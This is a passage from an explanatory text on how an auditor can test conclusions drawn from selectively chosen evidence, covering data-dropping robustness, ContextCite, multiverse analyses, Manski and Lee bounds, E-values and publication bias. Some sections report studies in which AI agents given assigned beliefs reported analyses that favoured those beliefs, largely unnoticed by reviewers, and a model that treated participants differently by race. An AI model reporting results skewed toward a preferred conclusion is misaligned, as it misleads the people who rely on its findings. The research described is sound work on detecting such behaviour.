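3. Sort the observations by score, starting with those whose removal moves the result furthest towards a reversal.
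4. Add up the predicted changes until the total is large enough to reverse the result. The number of observations used, divided by the size of the dataset, is the metric.
5. Remove those observations and run the original analysis once more.

The last step makes the method useful even though the scores are approximate. If the result reverses, the auditor has found a set that reverses it, and the smallest such set can be no larger than this one. If the result doesn't reverse, the search is inconclusive. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene activity data, notes that the approximation is best for small subsets.

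Broderick and colleagues tried the method on a study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Oregon had allocated places by lottery, and the study estimated the effect of coverage on people who enrolled because they won. Coverage raised the share of people who did not describe their health as poor by 9.9 percentage points (standard error 1.8). Removing 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample, turned the estimate slightly negative. Removing 219 people, or 0.94%, produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

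In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the estimated effect on business profits from −4.5 to +0.4. The original estimate had a standard error of 5.9, so the sign of the effect was already uncertain. But removing 15 households gave an estimate of +7.0 with a standard error of 2.5, which is statistically significant.

Other results survived much larger deletions. An estimate of how cash payments affected spending by poor Mexican households changed sign only after the removal of 697 observations, or 6.6% of the sample.

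The metric describes a worst case, because the method looks for the 155 people whose removal would change the Oregon result most. Losing 155 people at random would hardly have affected it. This makes the metric suitable for an auditor who suspects that someone chose the data. A large sample is no protection. Standard errors shrink as a dataset grows, but the fraction of the data that must be removed to reverse a result does not grow with it, and depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the variation in the data. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to hold in slightly different populations, rather than discarding them.

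The same kind of fragility affects rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena ranks models from the votes of users who compare two answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, the model that moved up had lost to a much smaller model. An AI system that received this ranking in a dossier and concluded that one of these two models was better would be basing that conclusion on two votes.

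#### ContextCite

Broderick's method needs a formula that changes smoothly with the weights, and a language model's verdict on a folder of documents has no such formula. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead use a simple approximation to the model's behaviour:

1. Split the context into parts, such as sentences.
2. Make many copies of the context, including or leaving out each part at random.
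3. For each copy, calculate the probability that the model would give its original response, and convert it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log odds from the parts present. The fitting method, called LASSO, sets the weights of most parts to zero.
5. Treat each remaining weight as the influence of that part on the response.

In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite fitted an accurate linear equation after 32 random deletions. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs, and removing every pair 4,753. ContextCite needs fewer because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that linear approximations have also worked well for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. The auditor can check the equation by using it to predict the effect of new random deletions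 and comparing the predictions with the model's responses.

Random deletion also handles redundancy better than removing one item at a time. Suppose the log odds of a verdict are 3 (a probability of about 95%) if the dossier contains at least one of two reports, and −3 (about 5%) if it contains neither. Removing one report has no effect, so single deletions give both a score of zero. With random deletions, half of the copies that lack one report also lack the other, and an ordinary linear fit gives each report a weight of 3. Both reports now have nonzero weights, although the fit wrongly predicts that removing only one would lower the log odds. With five interchangeable reports, each weight falls to about 0.4, because copies that lack one report seldom lack the other four.

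ContextCite needs the probability of a response, which an auditor can't always get. Windisch did not analyse probabilities because the three companies' systems did not consistently provide comparable ones. An auditor without them can estimate the probability by running each altered dossier many times, but the extra runs cancel much of the computation ContextCite saves. For a dossier of ten items, testing each one separately takes less computation anyway.

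The weights identify the text that caused the response, whether or not that text supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, ContextCite should identify that sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence might find nothing.

### Re-running the conclusion under other selection rules

Evaluators normally choose evidence by rules, such as "only recent tests" or "only tests by accredited laboratories", so deleting items one at a time does not reflect how they work. Several rules may be reasonable. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the defensible choices at each stage and runs every combination. A specification curve shows the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one underneath. An auditor can apply the same method to a dossier by building one version under each defensible selection rule and giving the model each version in turn.

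Suppose the question is now whether a product passes at least 80% of relevant tests. Of the 20 test reports, 15 record a pass, but it is debatable which reports are relevant because some tests used an older version of the product and the manufacturer ran some itself.

| Tests included | All dates | Recent only |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratories | 15 of 20 (75%): no | 9 of 10 (90%): yes |
| Manufacturer's laboratory only | 11 of 12 (92%): yes | 6 of 6 (100%): yes |
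| Outside laboratories only | 4 of 8 (50%): no | 3 of 4 (75%): no |

An evaluator who chose recent tests from all laboratories would produce the dossier of nine passes and one failure. That rule is reasonable, but the answer depends on it. The table also shows that the disagreement is between laboratories, because the product does worse in outside ones whichever dates the auditor includes. An auditor who has only the dossier can fill in the right-hand column but not the left.

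Three of the six rules lead to yes, but this does not mean that the answer has a 50% chance of being yes, because the auditor could change that share by adding more versions of one rule, such as several cut-off dates. The rules also need justification, because a careless auditor can make a sound conclusion look fragile by including rules that nobody should use. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites an argument by Del Giudice and Gangestad that most multiverse analyses do not explain why the alternatives they include are not arbitrary.

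#### When many analysts receive the same data

Even people who have all the data can reach different conclusions from it. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether players with darker skin were more likely to receive red cards. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds were 31% higher for players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not.

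The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. The analysts' expertise, prior beliefs and peer ratings did not readily explain why their results differed. An evaluator who submitted only one of the 29 analyses could therefore choose the conclusion without submitting work that looked poor. The study recommends a multiverse analysis or specification curve for researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

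AI systems have made such studies much easier to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the football data. Another model checked each analysis for serious faults and accepted 67%. The accepted analyses still disagreed, and on a question about television news and political views they even disagreed about the direction of the effect.

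In some runs, the instructions described the hypothesis as implausible. In others, they encouraged the model to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Rejecting faulty analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

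Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that telling an AI agent what to believe could be enough to change the result it reported. They told agents to hold opposing views on a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and reported one. The agents tended to report results that agreed with their assigned views, and on immigration the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The longer search may explain why belief mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which result to report.

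Reviewers could rarely have caught this from the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics assessed each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three accepted the report in 78% of cases.

Miao and colleagues also used the agents to map the range of possible results. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, 71% of which gave a negative estimate of the effect. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, so someone who read only one analysis would see much less uncertainty than there was.

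To judge whether a reported result is unusual, they propose the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(result ≤ reported result) and P(result ≥ reported result)

Here P is the share of acceptable analyses that give such a result. A small m-value means that few other analyses gave a result as extreme. If the human researchers had reported analyses drawn at random from this collection, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The agents' analyses cost about $100 in total, so an auditor could afford to make the same comparison.

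The m-value depends on which analyses the agents try, and an unusual analysis may be unusual because it is better than the rest. The comparison is also incomplete if the agents' choices don't cover everything that matters. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts did not fit the categories drawn up to classify them. They also describe a study of human analysts in which the recorded choices left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained. They built their own system to identify the choices from the analysts' code instead of starting from a fixed list.

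### A dossier of agreeing items

An evaluator who wanted to show that immigration does not reduce support for the welfare state could choose from more than 1,200 of Miao and colleagues' analyses, all of which had passed review. Ten of them would make a consistent and apparently sound set of evidence. If an auditor removed any one of the ten, or any nine, what remained would still support the same conclusion.

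Deleting inputs tests whether a conclusion relies on particular items the model received. It cannot reveal what the evaluator left out. If ten items all agree, the conclusion survives every deletion test, however the evaluator picked them. Ten passing results from a pool of 20 tests are strong evidence if the evaluator drew them at random but, as calculated earlier, nearly worthless if the evaluator set out to show ten passes. The model receives the same reports in both cases, so every deletion gives the same result.

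As with removing inputs, an auditor can't learn how many failures the evaluator withheld by replacing them, only how many would change the model's answer. For example, if the model compares the dossier's pass rate with 80%, changing three of the ten passes to failures will reverse its answer.

A deletion test used alone can favor the worse dossier. Suppose an honest evaluator draws ten reports at random and gets eight passes and two failures. The model answers yes, but removing a single pass lowers the rate to 78% and reverses the answer. Another evaluator leaves out any failures and submits ten passes, and no deletion reverses the answer. An auditor relying only on this test would trust the second dossier more. To discover that it was selected for passes, the auditor has to consider evidence outside the dossier.

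## How much omitted evidence would overturn a conclusion

An auditor who has only the dossier can't tell what the evaluator left out, but can calculate how unfavorable the omitted evidence would have to be to reverse the conclusion. The auditor then has to judge whether such evidence plausibly exists.

### Worst-case bounds

In the running example, the model receives 10 of 20 test reports, 9 passes and 1 failure. If the ten unseen reports are all failures, 9 of the 20 tests passed, or 45%. If they are all passes, 19 passed, or 95%. Without an assumption about how the evaluator chose the reports, the auditor can conclude only that the pass rate is between 45% and 95%. The claim that at least 80% of the tests passed requires at least 16 passes, so it is false if four or more of the unseen reports are failures.

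The economist Charles Manski proposed bounds of this kind for missing survey data in 1989. Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, extended them to medical and social treatments, where the missing data are the outcomes people would have had under a treatment they did not receive. For a dossier of passes and failures, write s for the share of the pool that the evaluator disclosed and r for the pass rate in the dossier. The pass rate of the whole pool then lies between

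sr and sr + (1 − s).

The width of the range is 1 − s, the share of the pool that is missing. More data would not narrow it if the disclosed share stayed the same. An evaluator who ran 2,000 tests and disclosed 1,000, including 900 passes, would leave the auditor with the same range of 45% to 95%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this an identification problem and distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. Disclosing a larger share does narrow the range. If the evaluator had supplied 18 of the 20 reports, 16 of them passes, the range would be 80% to 90%, and the claim would hold whatever the last two reports contained.

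Many researchers find such bounds too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped develop a similar worst-case method for surveys in the 1950s but later decided that its results were too conservative. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) raises the same problem with worst-case bounds on treatment effects, which often include zero. The method also requires an outcome with a highest and a lowest possible value. If the reports gave repair costs instead of passes and failures, one omitted bill could raise the average by any amount.

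Manski replies that a wide range shows how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions. In the example, a reader who assumes that the unseen reports resemble the seen ones gets a pass rate of exactly 90%, but nothing in the dossier supports that assumption. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

A moderate assumption can still narrow the range considerably. In an example from Manski, three clinicians' records lack some outcomes, so they place patients' chance of survival only within ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 50% and 60%. An auditor could combine incomplete dossiers from several laboratories in the same way, provided the product is equally likely to pass in each.

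### Limiting the strength of selection

In the worst case, the evaluator disclosed every pass and withheld ten of the eleven failures. An auditor who thinks such extreme selection unlikely can ask how strong the selection would have to be to make the claim false. If a pass was g times as likely to be disclosed as a failure, the odds of a pass in the dossier, 9 to 1, are g times the odds in the pool, so the odds in the pool are 9/g. The claim requires a pass rate of at least 80%, or odds of at least 4 to 1, so it is false if 9/g is less than 4, which means g is greater than 2.25.

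This agrees with the earlier count of four unseen failures. For any number of unseen failures, the auditor can calculate the share of passes and the share of failures that the evaluator disclosed, and g is the ratio of the two.

| Failures among the ten unseen reports | Pass rate for all 20 | Passes disclosed | Failures disclosed | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 of 18 | 1 of 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 85% | 9 of 17 | 1 of 3 | 1.6 |
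| 3 | 80% | 9 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 75% | 9 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 45% | 9 of 9 | 1 of 11 | 11.0 |

The claim barely holds with three unseen failures, which make g exactly 2.25, but a fourth would raise g to 3.0 and make the claim false.

g describes only which reports reached the model, so a high value does not prove that the evaluator meant to mislead. If 15 of the 20 tests passed, a random draw of ten reports would include nine or more passes about 15% of the time. An auditor who rules out deliberate selection still has to allow for chance.

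#### Rosenbaum's sensitivity parameter

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a similar measure for studies that compare treated and untreated people without assigning the treatment at random. Researchers pair people who look alike in the data, but the two may still differ in some way nobody recorded. Rosenbaum's parameter, Γ (gamma), limits how much this hidden difference can affect who gets treated. If Γ is 1, both members of a pair had the same odds of treatment, as in a randomized experiment. If Γ is 2, one may have had up to twice the odds of the other. The researcher raises Γ until the hidden difference could explain the result.

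Suppose the outcomes differ in ten pairs and the treated person did better in nine of them. If the treatment has no effect and Γ is 1, the treated person has a one-half chance of doing better in each pair, and the chance of this happening in nine or more pairs is 1.1%. A hidden difference can raise the chance in each pair to as much as Γ/(1 + Γ). The chance of nine or more is then up to 4.6% at Γ = 1.5 and up to 10.4% at Γ = 2. The result stops being significant at the usual 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.54.

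Both examples involve nine favorable results and one unfavorable one, but Γ and g measure different things. Γ concerns who received a treatment, in a study where the researcher sees everyone's outcome, whereas g concerns which outcomes the evaluator disclosed. Only the cutoff for Γ allows for chance. Γ is also a ratio of odds, while g is a ratio of probabilities. With three unseen failures, the odds of disclosure are 9 to 7 for a pass and 1 to 3 for a failure, a ratio of about 3.9, while g is 2.25. An auditor who quotes a limit on selection therefore has to specify which ratio it refers to.

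### Hidden factors within a study

When the dossier contains a medical or social study, the auditor may also need to know whether the study's own result could be wrong. Confounding is a common concern. It occurs when a third factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, making them look causally linked. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed the E-value, which is the weakest link an unmeasured confounder could have with both the treatment and the outcome and still account for the whole result, assuming the two links are equally strong.

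Their example is a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants fed only breast milk. The researchers had adjusted for family income and other factors but not for smoking. Suppose that smoking in the home multiplies the risk of death by up to 4 and is up to twice as common among families who use formula. The most that smoking could inflate the risk ratio is

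(4 × 2) / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6,

so the true ratio would still be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4.

The E-value removes the need to guess these two numbers. Set both of them to the same value x, so that the greatest possible inflation is x²/(2x − 1), and find the x at which this equals the observed risk ratio, RR. The solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 3.9, the E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9), or about 7.3. A confounder that multiplied the risk of death by 7.3, and was 7.3 times as common among formula-fed infants, could account for the whole result. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.8 to 8.7, and the E-value for its lower end is 3.0.

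A result can be statistically strong and still have a low E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two other reported benefits of breastfeeding. The link with less childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. The link with less ovarian cancer in mothers had a weaker p-value, 0.006, and an E-value of 3.4. (For a risk ratio below 1, the formula uses its inverse.)

When a study reports an odds ratio for an outcome that affects at least 15% of people, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of that ratio before applying the E-value formula. An odds ratio of 4 then has an E-value of 3.4. An auditor who skipped this step would get 7.5.

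#### Bounds for selection bias

The E-value does not cover selection bias, which VanderWeele and Ding list separately. In *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, Smith and VanderWeele (2018) derived bounds on this bias for studies that include only part of the population. Their main example is a Brazilian study of the Zika virus and microcephaly, a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. The odds of microcephaly were 73.1 times as high after infection, but the study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. If access to medical care affected both the risk of microcephaly and the chance of an abortion, leaving out those pregnancies could have distorted the result.

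The bound uses four associations, because the hidden factor can be related to the outcome and to selection, and each relationship can differ between exposed and unexposed people. It also assumes that the hidden factor and the exposure account for any link between selection and the outcome. Smith and VanderWeele suppose that access to care changes the risk of microcephaly by a factor of up to 2 in both groups, and that its associations with selection are 1.7 among infected women and 1.5 among the rest. The greatest possible inflation is then

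(2 × 1.7)/(2 + 1.7 − 1) × (2 × 1.5)/(2 + 1.5 − 1) ≈ 1.51,

which would lower the estimate from 73.1 to 48.4.

If all four associations are equal, the smallest value that could explain away a risk ratio is

√RR + √(RR − √RR).

This is the E-value formula applied to √RR, because the inflation is now the product of two equal factors. For a risk ratio of 3, the E-value is about 5.4 and the selection measure is 2.9. The selection measure is 16.6 for the Zika result and 6.7 for its lower confidence limit of 13.0. Smith and VanderWeele think it unlikely that all four associations are so strong, and conclude that selection does not explain the link.

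*SelectionBias* (Zetterstrom and Waernbaum, 2023) describes software that calculates the same bound, a tighter version of it, and a bound based only on the observed data. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to studies with several biases at once, combining confounding, selection and misclassification in one calculation.

None of these methods accounts for studies missing from the dossier, because they all deal with people missing from a single study. If the evaluator had withheld three other studies that found no link between Zika and microcephaly, the selection measure for the study in the dossier would still be 16.6. For missing studies, the auditor can use g or calculate how many omitted studies it would take to reverse the conclusion. That number is related to the fail-safe N used in meta-analysis.

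### Lee bounds

Sometimes an experiment affects which results researchers can see. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people that the government had evaluated using a lottery. Lee wanted to know whether training raised hourly wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the training affected who had a job. So although the lottery had made the two full groups comparable, the employed people in each group might not be.

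Suppose that 60 of 100 trained people have jobs, compared with 54 of 100 untrained people. If training never costs anyone a job, six of the 60 are working only because of it. Nobody can tell which six, so Lee considers the two extremes:

1. Remove the six lowest-paid trained workers and compare the average wage of the other 54 with that of the untrained workers. This gives the largest possible effect.
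2. Put those six back, remove the six highest-paid trained workers instead, and compare again. This gives the smallest possible effect.

The share to remove is the difference between the two employment rates divided by the higher rate. When the rates are nearly equal, there is little to remove, so the bounds can be narrow even if most of the data are missing. In the 90th week after the lottery, about 54% of people had no wage, yet Lee's estimated bounds on the effect were 4.2% and 4.3%.

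Allowing for sampling error, Lee could reject effects on wages at four years that were below −3.7% or above 11.2%. Worst-case bounds for the same date ran from about −75% to 80%, because more than 40% of people had no job and those bounds allow their missing wages to fall anywhere in the wage range.

Lee gets the narrower range by assuming that training affects employment in only one direction. That would be false if, for example, job counselling helped some people into work and persuaded others to return to college. We can't tell for certain from the data whether it is true. The range also applies only to people who would have had jobs with or without training.

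Auditors face the same problem when a model gives a usable answer in only some trials. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two urns a colored chip came from. A model saw one chip and received another participant's report of a second. Before combining the evidence, it had to state how likely the participant was to tell the truth. The researchers counted an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the participant, because a report with that reliability carries no weight.

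OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, declined to assess the participant in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black and in 9% when it described the participant as white. In the remaining sessions, it trusted Black participants slightly more, with an average reliability of 0.85 compared with 0.81. But the model might have declined to assess the Black participants it would have trusted least, which would raise the average for Black participants.

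To test this, Arnold and colleagues removed sessions with white participants until the same share of sessions remained for both groups, first removing those with the highest trust and then those with the lowest. The extra trust in Black participants was between 0.010 and 0.092, so it was positive even in the least favorable case. With less reasoning, the range was 0.004 to 0.054. These bounds assume that describing someone as Black never makes the model less likely to decline. That assumption fits Luna's overall rates, but another OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra, declined white participants more often, so an auditor would need to check it for each model.

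Lee bounds could help in the three-arm test for selection neglect. If a model gives no probability in 40% of trials when an interested party chose the reports but in only 10% when the reports were drawn at random, comparing only the trials with answers could be misleading.

### Adding adverse evidence until the verdict changes

Formulas for tipping points need numbers, and many dossiers consist of letters, inspection notes and reports that nobody can reduce to a pass rate. An auditor can find the tipping point of a model's verdict on such a dossier by experiment:

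1. Write or collect a series of adverse items, from mild to severe. For a machine, these might be a cosmetic defect, a stoppage that the operator fixed, an unexplained brake failure, and a brake failure that injured someone.
2. Have people who don't know the model's answers rank the items by how strongly they count against the conclusion.
3. Add one item to the original dossier and run the model many times, with the item in different positions. Repeat for each item in the series.
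4. Run the same test with a neutral item of similar length, in case extra text alone changes the answer.
5. Record the mildest item that reverses the verdict in most runs, and check that the more severe items reverse it too.
6. Ask whether an item like that could plausibly be in the pool.

The auditor can also add several items at once, but each should describe a different event. Naphade found that repeating one document in different words can sway a model more than several different documents would.

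#### The correct tipping point

When the strength of each item is known, the auditor can compare the model's tipping point with the correct one. In the earlier example, five passes drawn at random raise the probability that a system is sound from 50% to 88%. The auditor now adds one failure from a separate test that was chosen in advance. The strength of that failure can vary, because some tests distinguish sound systems from unsound ones better than others.

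| How many times as likely the failure is from an unsound system | Correct probability that the system is sound |
|---|---|
| No failure added | 88% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 49% |
| 16 | 32% |

The five passes made the system 7.6 times as likely to be sound as unsound, so the probability that it is sound falls below one-half only if the failure is more than 7.6 times as likely to come from an unsound system as from a sound one. A model that reverses its conclusion when this ratio is 2 is overreacting, and one that reverses it only at 16 gives the failure too little weight.

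The correct tipping point also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on the selection rule. If approving an unsound system does twice as much harm as approving a sound one does good, the model should approve only if the probability that the system is sound is above 67%, and a failure of strength 4 is enough to reverse the decision. If the evaluator deliberately chose the five passes, they are almost no evidence that the system is sound, and even the mildest adverse item should bring the probability below 50%.

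#### Why the model's tipping point may differ

A model that neglects selection starts out too confident, so it will need more adverse evidence than it should to change its conclusion. It may also rely on its training, or give a reasonable probability and then a verdict that doesn't match. In Arnold and colleagues' experiment, which had an exact correct answer, nine of the ten model configurations combined the evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, given how much they trusted the participant. But that trust varied widely. Participants told the truth 80% of the time, a rate the models were not given. Terra trusted them completely in 59% to 66% of sessions and gave their reports no weight in 33% to 39%.

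Differences like these can move a tipping point a long way. Suppose that one urn contains 80% red chips and the other 80% blue, and a model rates the mostly red urn 10 times as likely as the other. Independent participants then each report a blue chip. If the model treats the reports as completely reliable, two are enough to reverse its conclusion. If it assigns them a reliability of 0.8, four are needed. At 0.5, no number of reports is enough.

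The wording of an adverse item therefore matters. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna that participants' reports were not always accurate, the share of participants it declined to assess rose from 34% to 72% among Black participants and from 13% to 37% among white participants. A model may ignore an added complaint if it is labeled "unconfirmed", so an auditor should test the same complaint without the label before concluding that the verdict is robust.

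The correct tipping point shows how much adverse evidence the conclusion can withstand, while the model's shows how much the evaluator could have included without changing the model's verdict. In the running example, the auditor can measure the model's tipping point by giving it all 20 reports and varying the number of failures among the ten new ones. The correct answer changes from yes to no at four new failures.

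If the model's answer changes from yes to no only at seven unfavorable reports, an evaluator with five could disclose them all and still get a wrong yes. The auditor then has to correct or replace the model, since a complete dossier would not prevent the mistake. If the answer changes at two, an evaluator with three unfavorable reports has a reason to withhold them even though the claim is true. A model whose answer changes at four gives the right answer for these complete dossiers, but it may still be wrong when it receives only half the reports.

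### Deciding what is plausible

A tipping point alone does not determine whether the conclusion is right, because someone still has to decide whether the omissions could be bad enough to reach it. Critics object that this leaves the result to personal judgement. VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge a similar complaint about older sensitivity analyses, in which researchers could choose assumptions that made their own results look robust.

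They propose reporting the tipping point itself. The researcher calculates that a confounder would need associations of 7.3 to overturn the result, and readers decide whether one that strong could exist. This still takes judgement, but the judgement is explicit, so someone who disagrees can say where. Similarly, an auditor's statement that "I assume that passes were no more than twice as likely to be disclosed as failures" is easier to examine than "the selection does not appear to be serious", because the evaluator's records could disprove it.

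Manski also regards credibility as subjective. The Oxford English Dictionary, he notes, defines "credible" as "believable" and vice versa, and he doubts that there is a deeper definition. But he argues that people who disagree about strong assumptions can often agree on what follows from weak ones. Even people who disagree about the evaluator's honesty can all accept that between 45% and 95% of the tests passed.

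Explicit numbers can also mislead, because readers may treat them as a universal scale. An E-value of 2.5 means more in a study that already adjusted for income, education and occupation than in one that adjusted only for education. A g of 2.25 would be alarming if a clerk had sent whichever reports were already digital, but easy to reach if a sales department had chosen them.

Information about similar products can make the judgement less arbitrary. Suppose that products of this kind have a 20% chance of failing each test, independently of the other tests. If the evaluator drew the ten reports at random, the chance that the other ten include at least four failures is about 12%. If the evaluator would have sent nine passes and one failure whenever the pool allowed it, that chance is about 37%. An auditor who will accept no more than a 20% risk of error would approve the claim in the first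 case and reject it in the second.

If the auditor sets that limit before calculating the tipping point, it is harder to adjust the limit to suit the answer. The auditor can also rely less on judgement by obtaining some of the unseen reports. Each one narrows the worst-case range by five percentage points.

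## Detecting selection from the evidence itself

Selection often leaves traces in the evidence that remains. Researchers in medicine and psychology have looked for such traces for decades because journals more often publish studies with favorable results, a tendency called publication bias. Authors and editors have therefore already selected the published studies of a drug. To test whether a method can detect that selection, researchers need a case in which someone later obtained all the studies, including the unpublished ones.

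### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained such a pool from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). A company that wants approval for a drug must register its trials with the FDA, state in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results. The researchers searched for a published article on each of 74 trials in the FDA's reviews, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

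| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

The journals reported 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive, but the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The 11 articles that presented a questionable or negative trial as positive highlighted a favorable result instead of the main outcome the company had specified. Nine of the 11 omitted the main outcome.

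In the previous section, g was the chance that a pass is disclosed divided by the chance that a failure is. Here, 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive were published with results that matched its verdict, compared with 3 of the other 36, so g was about 12. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

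The selection also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the published trials alone, the FDA's figures give 0.37, so missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the difference. The rest comes from what the articles reported about the published trials.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive and reported 7 of the other 15 accurately, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs, so g falls to about 2. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, but the two were equal when the researchers counted only doses that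 the FDA had clearly approved. An auditor who applied the older g to the newer drugs would have been far too suspicious of the published results.

### Small studies and large ones

The most common way to look for missing studies is a funnel plot. Each study is a dot plotted by its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter more widely, so a complete set of dots should look like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty.

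Suppose that a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 in every study and that journals publish only significant results, meaning estimates at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. A large study with a standard error of 0.05 needs an estimate of at least 0.10 to be published. About 98% of such studies reach it, and their average estimate is 0.20. A small study with a standard error of 0.2 needs at least 0.39. Only 17% reach that, and their average estimate is 0.50. The average published effect is therefore two and a half times as large in small studies as in large ones.

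In 1997 the epidemiologist Matthias Egger and his colleagues turned this pattern into a test. One version fits the line

effect = a + b × standard error,

giving more weight to precise studies. If b differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the plot is asymmetrical.

The test can detect publication bias only if small and large studies would have given the same average effect without it. But small trials may enrol sicker patients, who benefit more from the treatment, and the plot will then be asymmetrical even if no studies are missing. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, advises against equating an asymmetrical plot with publication bias. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* gives the same warning and adds that the tests have low power, so they often miss real asymmetry.

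Funnel plots would not have exposed the 23 missing antidepressant trials. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, drew one for each of the 12 drugs from the published results and saw no sign of stronger effects in small trials. One likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones (medians of 146 and 153 patients), so they left no gap at the bottom of the funnel. Another is that each drug had only about four published trials.

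### The shape of significant p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014), in *P-Curve*, proposed a test that uses only significant results, so that it does not matter how many others stayed in the drawer. The shape of the distribution depends on how the results arose:

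- If there is no real effect, every p-value is equally likely, so there are as many between 0.04 and 0.05 as below 0.01.
- If there is a real effect, low p-values are more common. When studies have a 46% chance of a significant result, about six fall below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05. When the chance is 79%, the ratio is about 18 to 1.
- If there is no real effect but researchers try one analysis after another and stop when they reach significance, p-values pile up just below 0.05. This practice is known as p-hacking.

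The simplest version of the test counts how many of the significant p-values are below 0.025. Without a real effect, about half should be, so the chance that five out of five are is 1/32, or about 3%.

P-curve tests whether selection alone could have produced the significant results. *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) points out that it does not test whether anyone withheld studies. A dossier can pass even if the evaluator left out half the pool, and the average effect in the dossier may still be much too high.

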